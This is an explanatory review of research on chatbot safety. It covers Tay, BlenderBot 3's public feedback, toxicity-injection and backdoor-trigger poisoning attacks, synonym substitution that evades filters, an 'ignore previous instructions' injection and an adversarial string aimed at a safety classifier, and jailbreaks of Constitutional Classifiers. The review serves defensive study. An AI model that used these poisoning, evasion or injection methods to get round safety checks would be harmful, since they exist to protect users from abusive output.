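The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Microsoft's Tay, which is older than any of these models. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and other offensive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which it did not describe.

*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu et al., 2023) treats Tay as a chatbot that learned from its conversations and was poisoned through them, probably by hand, but notes that little technical information about the incident is available. Tay made some of its offensive posts because users told it to repeat after them, which need not involve any learning. The incident therefore shows that a group of users can quickly make a public chatbot offensive, but it is unclear how much of Tay's behaviour was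 due to learning.

### The public release of BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Users could mark each reply with a thumbs up or down and give a reason for disliking it. Meta planned to retrain BlenderBot 3 only in large batches rather than continuously, which gave the company time to filter the data. Within days of the launch, news outlets were quoting replies in which the chatbot criticised Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, or claimed that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election.

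Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations that users had agreed to share up to 17 November. They called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. Three crowdworkers judged each of about 13,000 sampled messages. The table shows the results in percent.

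| | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's messages judged good | 83.1 | 85.5 | 77.2 |
| Users' messages judged good | 66.3 | 75.4 | 45.5 |
| Chatbot's messages judged inappropriate | 1.1 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| Users' messages judged inappropriate | 10.3 | 4.8 | 23.0 |

The chatbot sent inappropriate messages much less often than its users did, but 1.1% of its 2.76 million messages in these conversations is still about 30,000. This count excludes the messages that the safety classifier caught and replaced, so the network alone would have produced more.

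The split between standard and adversarial conversations is crude, and Xu and colleagues call it relatively arbitrary. A single flagged message is enough to classify a conversation of 19 messages or fewer as adversarial. A user who swears once can therefore end up in the same group as one who spends an hour trying to provoke the chatbot.

The rates also depend on who uses the chatbot. After the release, many users wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook or Zuckerberg. Xu and colleagues had seen far fewer adversarial conversations in a small trial before the release, for which they recruited users through advertisements. They think media coverage and the design of the website made a large difference, so another chatbot with the same weights might have quite different rates.

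### Deciding whose feedback to trust

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are noisy. Crowdworkers judged that 45.8% of the replies users had marked as inappropriate were good. Some users may have pressed the button as a joke or to mislead the model, but people also disagree about what is inappropriate.

Ju and colleagues studied deliberate sabotage in a companion project that Shuster and colleagues summarise. When all users were helpful, a model trained on their data had an error rate of 4%. When half were trolls, the rate was 31%. Removing suspicious examples one at a time reduced it to 19%, and also considering each user's other contributions reduced it to 12%. Even with perfect knowledge of who the trolls were, it was 8%.

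One of their methods scores example *i* by

$$u_i + \alpha \sum_{j \ne i} u_j$$

where *u* is a trustworthiness score, the sum covers the same user's other examples, and *α* sets how much these count. A doubtful message from a reliable user may stay in the data, while the same message from a persistent troll is removed. This assumes that trolls keep their accounts. An attacker who opens a new account for every conversation leaves less of a record to judge.

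Xu and colleagues used a simpler version. They trained a classifier to predict whether people would like a reply, then discarded feedback from users whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings disagreed with its predictions too often. This raised the classifier's accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training it instead on more reliable labels from paid crowdworkers gave 88.8%, with only about a quarter as many labels.

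### Unsafe replies as negative examples

The retrained model is called BlenderBot 3x. Xu and colleagues first used a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 to try different ways of training on the collected conversations. Simply adding the users' messages to the training data lowered the share of replies that their classifier rated as good from 83.3% to 79.0%. They got better results by having the classifier label the chatbot's own replies, then training the chatbot to imitate the good ones and avoid the bad ones.

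To train against a bad reply, they used the Cringe loss. For each token in the bad reply, it picks another token that the model considers likely at that point and applies the penalty

$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s^-}}$$

where *s*⁻ is the score of the bad token and *s*⁺ that of the alternative. The penalty shrinks as the alternative pulls ahead.

This raised the share of good replies to 90.4%, and a second round raised it to 94.5%. However, imitating the good replies without penalising the bad ones had achieved 90.3%. Penalising the bad replies did increase the overlap with replies written by experts, from 16.64 to 17.48. The shares of good replies may also be inflated, since the same classifier labelled the training data and scored the results.

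None of this made the model safer, so Xu and colleagues tried several additions. The table shows the percentage of replies the quality classifier rated as good, and the percentage a safety classifier rated as safe in the most adversarial conversations.

| Training | Good | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Original 3B model | 83.3 | 64.2 |
| Trained on labelled replies | 90.4 | 59.8 |
| + unsafe replies as negative examples | 71.3 | 64.8 |
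| + one stock reply after unsafe contexts | 39.7 | 99.4 |
| + varied stock replies that name the topic | 87.7 | 99.4 |
| + varied stock replies, penalised in safe contexts | 90.4 | 99.6 |
| The previous method + unsafe replies as negative examples | 88.8 | 99.8 |

Using unsafe replies as negative examples was not enough, because the model often became incoherent. Xu and colleagues suggest that it had learned to avoid certain replies without learning what to say instead. This is likely with the Cringe loss, because the alternative it promotes is another token that already had a high probability under the model.

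Stock replies solved this problem by giving the model something to imitate. With only one stock reply, the model used it far too often, even in harmless conversations. Training worked better when the replies varied, for example by naming the topic and proposing a different one, and when the model was penalised for using them after safe messages. A stock reply contains nothing offensive, so a score above 99% mainly shows that the model had learned when to change the subject.

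Xu and colleagues then retrained the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 in three rounds. They discarded good examples from users who had also sent unsafe messages. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new model's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for the old one, and found 0.4% inappropriate, down from 1.3%.

This comparison used 213 conversations whose contexts the researchers had judged safe, so it doesn't show how the large model responds to hostile users. The evidence about adversarial conversations comes from the automatic scores of the 3B versions. In 957 public conversations, users marked 0.07% of the new model's replies and 0.15% of the old model's as inappropriate, a difference of only a few replies.

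### Injecting offensive content on purpose

Weeks and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker can do to a chatbot that retrains on its conversations. Such a chatbot usually learns only from users' messages, so that it doesn't reinforce its own mistakes. Every message from a malicious user therefore becomes an example of how to reply. If the chatbot says something polite and the attacker answers with an insult, the next version learns to answer polite messages with insults.

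Weeks and colleagues attacked a 140-million-parameter BART fine-tuned on everyday conversations and a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot. For each chatbot, they generated 24,000 ten-turn conversations, with other chatbots playing the users. In some of the conversations, an automated agent sent an offensive message at each of its turns. They then retrained the chatbots and used a classifier to measure how often they replied offensively. The table shows the highest percentage of offensive replies that any of three kinds of agent produced.

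| Conversations poisoned | BART, after inoffensive messages | BART, after offensive messages | BlenderBot, after inoffensive messages | BlenderBot, after offensive messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 13.78 | 0.20 | 4.74 |
| 10% | 3.42 | 37.80 | 2.66 | 31.78 |
| 30% | 21.98 | 60.52 | 7.60 | 43.22 |

With 1% of conversations poisoned, polite users would hardly notice the attack, but hostile users would get many more hostile replies. To reach polite users often, the attacker needs a large share of all conversations, which is hard to achieve on a popular service. The true rates of offensive replies are probably somewhat higher, because the classifier missed about a third of the offensive text in its own test.

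Agents that wrote insults to suit the conversation usually did more damage than one that picked insults at random from a dataset, presumably because the chatbot could learn when to use them. Such agents were easy to build, since a prompt with one example was enough to make GPT-J, a public language model, act as one.

A backdoor is a more selective attack that makes the chatbot offensive when a message contains a chosen trigger word, but otherwise leaves its behavior normal. To plant one, the agent sends a harmless message containing the trigger, waits for the reply, then sends an insult. With 10% of conversations poisoned, BART gave offensive replies to 74.82% of messages with the trigger and 1.30% of messages without it, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor.

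Weeks and colleagues conclude that BlenderBot is more resilient than BART, and suggest that its training on empathetic and engaging conversations protects it. But BlenderBot is also a larger model, and they retrained it with different settings, including batches 16 times the size, so the cause is uncertain. BlenderBot also lost this resilience when the agent's insults were more repetitive. At a 30% injection rate, the backdoor's success rate rose from 2.18% to 99.50%.

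Filtering offensive messages out of the training data worked well until the attacker adapted. After a 30% attack, a filter reduced BART's rate of offensive replies to offensive messages from 60.52% to 5.86%. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms to evade such filters, the rate with the filter in place was 36.72%. Adding a second filter on the chatbot's replies reduced this to 18.24%. The attacker didn't need access to the defender's filter and used a different public filter to develop the wording.

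The main limitation is that all the users were chatbots. Weeks and colleagues also did not test defences that look for suspicious accounts, which had worked best in Ju and colleagues' experiments. Real operators could combine those defences with the ones Weeks and colleagues tested.

### Optimus

In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) propose a defence that doesn't need an accurate filter. They tested it on BART, BlenderBot and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat, an assistant trained to refuse harmful requests. They mixed harmful examples directly into PersonaChat rather than simulating users. In one experiment, 30% of the training examples were insults, threats and other openly offensive replies. In the other, 10% were DiaSafety replies that are harmful in context because they agree with offensive statements, express biased opinions or ignore risks.

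The defence has three steps. First, a classifier flags suspicious examples. Cheruvu and colleagues ask LLaMA-2-Chat whether it would be safe to continue the conversation and treat "no" as a flag. Second, they keep the context of each flagged example but replace the reply, either with a stock sentence or with an empathetic answer that LLaMA-2-Chat writes for it. Third, they train the chatbot to prefer the new reply *y*ₙ to the old one *y*ₒ by minimising

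$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_n \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_n \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_o \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_o \mid x)}\right)$$

Here *π* is the chatbot, *π*_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this step, *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* limits how far the chatbot moves from the copy. This method, called direct preference optimisation, avoids the problem Xu and colleagues had with negative examples because every bad reply comes with a good one to the same message.

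The table shows the response toxicity rate, the percentage of replies to harmful messages that a classifier judged harmful. The defended versions use the LLaMA-2-Chat classifier and the empathetic replacements. Cheruvu and colleagues tested the third step only on LLaMA-2-Chat because replacing replies was enough for the other two.

| Training data | BlenderBot, openly offensive | BART, openly offensive | LLaMA-2-Chat, openly offensive | BlenderBot, harmful in context | BART, harmful in context | LLaMA-2-Chat, harmful in context |
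|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoned examples | 4.6 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 13.1 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| Poisoned | 14.2 | 22.8 | 50.8 | 69.9 | 79.8 | 59.6 |
| Flagged examples removed | 6.5 | 12.6 | 28.2 | 42.6 | 52.1 | 44.1 |
| Flagged replies replaced | 0 | 0 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Replaced, with preference training | – | – | 1.2 | – | – | 3.2 |

BlenderBot again resisted open insults best, but it barely resisted the second kind of harm, even though the injection rate was only a third as high. The small version had agreed with a quarter of toxic statements in Sun and colleagues' tests, so its friendly training may have taught it to avoid insults but not to object to toxic statements. LLaMA-2-Chat was the easiest of the three to make openly offensive. Fine-tuning on poisoned data evidently undid its safety training.

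Replacing replies works much better than removing them. Some harmful examples get past the classifier either way, but the chatbot also learns from the replacements how to answer similar messages well. The third step, preference training, matters most when the classifier is weak. When OpenAI's moderation service flagged the replies, LLaMA-2-Chat's rate of replies that were harmful in context was 19.5% after replacement, and preference training lowered it to 9.7%.

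Cheruvu and colleagues claim that Optimus tolerates a classifier that misses 85% of the harmful examples in one category. This is true for biased opinions and ignored risks, but less so for replies that agree with offensive statements, the largest category. When the classifier missed 85% of those, 46% of the chatbot's replies were still harmful, compared with 60% without a defence and 13.1% without an attack.

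Optimus also did well against Weeks and colleagues' attack with synonyms. It reduced BART's rate of offensive replies to offensive messages from 54.78% to 0.64%, compared with 18.08% for two layers of filtering. Fine-tuning took 2.49 hours instead of 1.22, plus the time needed to write the replacements. The classifiers used to measure these rates miss about 40% of harmful replies, so the low rates don't mean that almost all harm has gone.

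### Prompt injection and poisoned documents in 2025 and 2026

A web page could give BlenderBot 2 false information, but an instruction hidden in the page would probably have had little effect, because the model wasn't trained to follow instructions. Current assistants are, and they may follow an instruction that an attacker has planted in a retrieved page, an email or a document. This attack is called prompt injection. It's more serious when the assistant can take actions, such as sending messages or running programs, because it can then cause harm beyond a bad reply.

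The classifier in Optimus is a small example of an assistant that has to examine text from strangers. Cheruvu and colleagues added a sentence to the harmful examples telling the classifier to ignore its previous instructions and print "yes", which meant the example was safe. This failed because the classifier's real instructions came after the example. Otherwise, it would have caught about 38% fewer harmful examples.

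Placing the instructions last did not stop a more elaborate attack. With full access to the classifier's weights, Cheruvu and colleagues found a 150-token string that made it label harmful examples as safe. The classifier then caught 52% fewer of them. The finished chatbot still gave harmful replies only 7.9% of the time, because Optimus can work with a weak classifier. An assistant that acts directly on what it reads has no second stage like Optimus unless its developer adds one.

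Attackers can also still poison the training data, and large datasets may protect a model less than their size suggests. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model of any of these sizes, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. If the number needed stays roughly constant, the share of the data an attacker must control falls as datasets grow.

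That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so it's uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough for more complex harmful behaviour or for much larger models. The number needed also depends on the kind of training. In Weeks and colleagues' experiments, 240 poisoned conversations, or 1% of the total, produced almost no backdoor in BART, but the same number raised its rate of offensive replies to offensive messages from under 1% to nearly 14%.

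## Filters, retraining and other defences

Most defences for these chatbots either check messages outside the model or train the model to reply differently. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) compared both approaches on the 2.7B BlenderBot in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. They measured how much people liked the conversation as well as how safe it was, because a chatbot can avoid offending people by dodging every question, but then it isn't worth talking to.

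They tested four kinds of defence:

- A safety classifier checks the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If it flags either, the program discards the draft and changes the subject.
- The developer trains the model itself to change the subject after unsafe messages, so that it needs no classifier when it runs.
- A topic classifier triggers a change of subject when the conversation turns to politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, or sex and relationships.
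- A control token in the context makes the model use fewer gendered words.

The program changes the subject by sending "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and suggesting one of 1,087 harmless topics, such as Cheetos. This stock reply becomes part of the conversation history, and the model answers the user's next message as usual.

### Build it, break it, fix it

A filter depends on the accuracy of its classifier. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) took a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and improved it through repeated attacks and retraining. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier labelled safe, with two tries to earn each of five points. After collecting 1,000 such messages, the researchers retrained the classifier and had workers attack the new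 version.

Over three rounds, the workers' average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then to 1.6 out of 5. They also had to become subtler, relying more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. When other workers wrote offensive messages with no classifier to beat, 18.2% of the messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% in the three adversarial rounds.

The table gives each classifier's F1 score in percent. The score combines the share of flagged messages that are offensive with the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags.

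| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
| Retrained on ordinary messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Retrained on adversarial messages | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored zero on the adversarial set because the set contains only messages that had fooled it. The comparison between the two retrained versions is fairer, since both had the same amount of new data. Training on adversarial examples greatly improved results on adversarial messages and lowered them by a few points elsewhere. On Wikipedia comments, the final version caught 86% of the offensive ones instead of 82%, but the share of its flags that were wrong rose from 15% to 29%.

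These classifiers judged each message alone. Dinan and colleagues point out that "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" When they let workers continue an existing conversation, one worker answered somebody who loved to read with "reading the menu doesnt count". The average score against their best classifier went back up to 2.89 in this setting.

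The classifier trained on 3,000 such replies had an F1 of 59.0% when its input was only the reply and 66.4% when the input also included the conversation. The gain from adding the conversation was about half as large when the input didn't mark where the conversation ended and the reply began.

### Bot-Adversarial Dialogue

People had written all of those messages, but an operator also needs to recognise unsafe replies from a chatbot. Xu and colleagues built their Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset by asking crowdworkers to hold 14-turn conversations with a chatbot and get it to say something unsafe. The workers labelled each reply, and three other people checked the labels. Most of the chatbots were versions of BlenderBot, and some already had a filter. The dataset has 5,784 conversations with about 79,000 messages. Around 40% of the messages are offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those.

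At first, many workers swore at the chatbot, and existing classifiers caught the swearing. After new instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics, the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages themselves but got more unsafe replies. Across the dataset, chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and 12.9% of safe ones.

The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each additional utterance in a conversation. Xu and colleagues believe this happened because workers were learning the particular chatbot's weaknesses. But the conversation history also contained more and more offensive material, which these models tend to imitate, and the analysis doesn't separate the two causes.

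A classifier trained with the new data reached an F1 of 80.8% on adversarial conversations, compared with 60.7% for one of the same size trained without it. Its F1 was slightly lower on ordinary offensive messages (93.6%, down from 95.1%) and on Wikipedia comments (83.3%, down from 84.8%). A version given only the last message still reached 78.3% on the adversarial conversations, so most of the gain came from the adversarial examples and only a little from the context.

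### How safe and how engaging the defended chatbots were

To compare the defences, Xu and colleagues took 180 fragments of adversarial conversations and had each chatbot write the next reply. Three people judged whether each reply was safe. In a separate test, people compared ordinary chats with a defended and an undefended chatbot and picked the chatbot they would rather talk to at length. The last column shows how often the chatbot changed the subject in ordinary chats. All figures are percentages, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from plain BlenderBot.

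| Chatbot | Safe replies to hostile users | Preferred to plain BlenderBot | Subject changed in ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 52.8 | 24* | – |
| DialoGPT, at least 20 tokens | 61.7 | 34* | – |
| BlenderBot (2.7B), plain | 55.0 | – | – |
| + classifier from Dinan and colleagues | 78.2 | 55 | 4.9 |
| + newer safety classifier | 87.2 | 45 | 2.6 |
| + classifier trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 94.4 | 47 | 0.3 |
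| + topic classifier only | 73.3 | 37* | 8.0 |
| + newer safety classifier and topic classifier | 92.2 | 50 | 8.0 |
| + Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and topic classifiers | 96.6 | 51 | 4.8 |
| Fine-tuned to change the subject | 75.6 | 46 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned to avoid gendered words | 55.6 | 50 | – |

Without a defence, DialoGPT and BlenderBot both gave unsafe replies almost half the time, but DialoGPT's were worse. Raters thought most people would object to 22.8% of its replies, compared with 12.2% of BlenderBot's.

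The filter trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue gave the best balance between blocking unsafe replies and preserving normal conversation. It left 10 unsafe replies out of 180, hardly ever interrupted an ordinary chat, and made no significant difference to how much people liked the chatbot. Adding the topic classifier removed only four more unsafe replies and made the chatbot change the subject much more often.

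The 94.4% probably overstates how well the filter would perform in future, because nobody had tried to get past it. The 180 fragments came from attacks on six other versions of BlenderBot, including two with older filters. The earlier rounds of "build it, break it, fix it" showed that people quickly learn to fool a classifier once they can see its decisions.

The topic classifier found 89% of the test messages about politics but only 32% of those about sex and relationships. The safety classifier flagged fewer than 10% of the messages on sensitive topics, so the two classifiers mostly detect different things. People disliked the chatbot with the topic classifier alone but not those that combined it with a safety classifier, and Xu and colleagues could not explain why. Adding a filter should not make a chatbot more engaging, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

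On Reddit contexts, controlling gendered words lowered the rate of male-gendered words from 10.4% to 4.4% and of female-gendered words from 2.7% to 1.5%. It also cut the share of replies that a safety classifier flagged from 10.0% to 5.3%. The method did not help against hostile users, but it was not meant to. Xu and colleagues still recommend it because people liked the chatbot just as much.

The remaining failures of the best safety filter resemble the "yes" example. One user asked whether BlenderBot would kill another person if no one could see. It replied that this was a tough question and that it didn't know if it could. The filter let the reply through, perhaps because the wording would suit any difficult question.

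Changing the subject can also be the wrong response, for example when a user says they want to hurt themselves. In Sun and colleagues' DiaSafety dataset, replying with an offer to talk about Cheetos would count as ignoring a risk to the user. Xu and colleagues did not study replies to such messages. They note that all their annotators were in the United States, and that labels based on majority agreement can overlook what offends a minority.

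### What error rates mean for users

A filter's error rates don't directly show how many unsafe replies will reach users, because this also depends on who is talking to the chatbot. Let *u* be the share of draft replies that are unsafe, *m* the share of those that the filter misses, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Over *N* turns,

$$\text{unsafe replies passed} = N\,u\,m, \qquad \text{harmless replies interrupted} = N\,(1-u)\,f$$

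The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the filter misses 10% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Suppose also that 1% of draft replies are unsafe when the users are ordinary and 40% when they are hostile.

| Per 10,000 turns | Ordinary users | Hostile users |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drafts | 100 | 4,000 |
| Unsafe replies passed | 10 | 400 |
| Harmless replies interrupted | 198 | 120 |

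The filter interrupts 288 turns with ordinary users, and 198 of those interruptions (69%) are false alarms. With hostile users, only 3% are false alarms, but the filter misses 40 times as many unsafe replies.

If the operator makes the filter stricter, so that it misses 5% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones, the effect depends on who is using the chatbot. With ordinary users, the stricter filter stops 5 more unsafe replies but causes 396 more needless interruptions. With hostile users, it stops 200 more unsafe replies and causes 240 more needless interruptions. A setting that makes sense during an attack may therefore interrupt ordinary users too often at other times.

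The example also treats the miss rate as fixed, although hostile users can look for whatever the filter misses. Even a user who learns nothing from failed attempts can keep trying. If each unsafe draft has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will pass.

### Building safe behaviour into the model

If the developer publishes the model, anyone who downloads it can leave out a separate filter. The filter also takes extra memory and computation. Xu and colleagues therefore tried to make the model safe without one. They ran a classifier over the training conversations and, wherever the last message or the human reply was unsafe, replaced the reply with a change of subject. They then trained the model on the altered conversations in the usual way.

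On Reddit contexts, this reduced the share of replies flagged by a classifier from 10.0% to 0.9%, but the model achieved this by changing the subject in 66.1% of its replies. When the altered conversations had a third of the weight in training, the model changed the subject in only 29.3% of its replies, and the classifier flagged 3.3% of them. In both cases it almost never changed the subject in the polite conversations of ConvAI2.

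When users were hostile, 75.6% of the trained model's replies were safe, compared with 87.2% for a filter using the same classifier. A filter checks the draft reply, while the trained model has to detect the danger from the context before it starts to write.

A model trained this way from the start can still lose the behaviour later. In a test with a 400-million-parameter model, a classifier flagged 0.05% of the replies to Reddit contexts after the first stage of training. When Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on ordinary crowdworker conversations, the rate rose to 13.2%. Nobody had added harmful material to the fine-tuning data, but it contained no changes of subject. When the researchers mixed enough of them in, the rate fell to 0.2%.

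They also tried several simpler methods:

- Removing unsafe examples from the first stage of training cut the flagged share from 15.9% to 5.8%. Removing all comments by authors who were often offensive cut it only to 11.1%, since many otherwise polite people are occasionally offensive.
- Forbidding listed words during decoding lowered BlenderBot's rate only from 10.0% to 9.1% or 7.9%, depending on the list.
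- A control token for a calm style reduced the rate from 16.1% to 3.8% on Reddit contexts. With hostile users it made no difference, as 60.0% of the calm model's replies were safe and 62.2% of those without the token.

The style token also creates a new risk. Setting it to "hostile" reduced the share of safe replies to 21.1%, so anyone who can edit the context could use it to make the chatbot abusive.

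### Training on examples of what not to say

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for unwanted tokens to the ordinary training loss. In Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, the penalty at step *t* is

$$-\sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where *C*ₜ is the set of unwanted tokens and *x*₍<ₜ₎ is the text so far. If the model gives an unwanted token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3. At a probability of 0.1 it is only 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on the bad tokens that the model is most likely to produce.

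Unlikelihood training was originally meant to stop repetition. With greedy decoding, 43% of the word sequences in a language model's output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to dialogue. On ConvAI2, it cut copying from the context by 69% and repetition within a reply by 89%, with little change in perplexity. Roller and colleagues also tried using it to reduce overused phrases in BlenderBot, but called their first results inconclusive.

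Li and colleagues also extended unlikelihood training to whole replies. When a reply contradicts something said earlier, training penalises each of its tokens in that context, while still rewarding the tokens of consistent replies. A developer can penalise unsafe replies in the same way. This suits harm that depends on context, because training can make "yes" less likely after a dangerous question without making it less likely elsewhere. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) had already used a similar idea against malicious replies.

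The penalty doesn't specify what the model should generate instead. Welleck and colleagues show that when an unwanted token has a probability above 0.5 and the penalty has the same weight as the normal loss, training raises the probability of every other token, suitable or not. This may help explain incoherent replies like those in the BlenderBot 3x experiments.

Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Learn What NOT to Learn*, addressed this by giving the model something to move towards as well as something to avoid. They fine-tuned one copy of a small BlenderBot on the safe part of Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and another on the unsafe part. They then trained a third copy, with next-token probabilities *p*, to minimise

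$$\xi L - \gamma\, D(p, p_{\text{unsafe}}) + \lambda\, D(p, p_{\text{safe}})$$

Here *L* is the ordinary training loss, the Greek letters are weights, and *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. Where the safe and unsafe copies agree, as they usually will on grammar, the last two terms cancel if their weights are equal. The extra training therefore acts mainly on the tokens where the copies differ.

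An automatic classifier gave the resulting model a toxicity score of 0.61, compared with 3.13 for the original BlenderBot and 2.48 for Mehrabi and colleagues' token masking. But a BlenderBot fine-tuned only on the safe replies, with no special loss, scored 1.16, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about 78% of the improvement over the original. Versions that only moved away from the unsafe copy or only towards the safe one scored 1.27 and 1.23 respectively, no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

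Human raters also found the new model safer than one using token masking and a BlenderBot trained on the whole dataset, including unsafe replies. Khalatbari and colleagues did not ask them to compare it with the version fine-tuned only on safe replies, which would show whether using unsafe examples is worth the extra work. All the tests used single exchanges, so they don't cover a user who leads the model to an unsafe reply over several turns.

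### Which attacks these defences address

A filter has to check the reply as well as the message to defend against ToxicBuddy and other methods of finding inoffensive triggers. Training the model to reply safely can help against both these triggers and echoing if the training data include similar situations.

Neither approach addresses DGSlow, and the DGSlow study tested no defence. A safety filter should let through a long reply about side dishes for salmon because the reply is safe. An operator would need a length limit or a separate check that the reply answers the message. Unlikelihood training could help if the extra length comes from repetition, but not if the model adds another sentence.

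Safety filters also don't stop someone from inferring a chatbot's persona from harmless answers, as Tang and colleagues' questioner does. When a model learns from its users, the defence has to start with the training data, as in Optimus. A filter on the finished chatbot might block many of the insults it learned from users, but the model would still have learned them.

### Safeguards in 2025 and 2026

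Developers of current assistants usually train the model to refuse harmful requests and also run classifiers on its input and output. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is one of the few published accounts with error rates for both. The company wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, mainly concerning chemical and other weapons, and used a language model to generate training examples from those rules. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

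The assistant's own training blocked 14% of 10,000 AI-generated attack prompts, so 86% succeeded. These prompts used known techniques for getting around refusals, so the 86% figure does not apply to plain harmful requests. With the classifiers, 4.4% of the attacks succeeded. Refusals in a sample of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and running costs rose by 23.7%.

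These rates correspond to about 38 extra refusals per 10,000 ordinary conversations and 440 successful attacks per 10,000 attempts. People who could adapt their attacks did better than the results from fixed prompts suggest. In a public test with 339 participants, four got past the safeguards on all eight forbidden questions.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a second version that judges each reply together with the request. Attackers got past the first version by having the assistant use harmless code names for dangerous ingredients, so that the reply looked innocent by itself. A classifier that takes little compute now screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to one that takes more. Anthropic reports that the new system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. That rate is for a system that targets a narrow range of very dangerous requests, which is easier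 to define than the insults and hateful opinions that the BlenderBot filters had to recognise.
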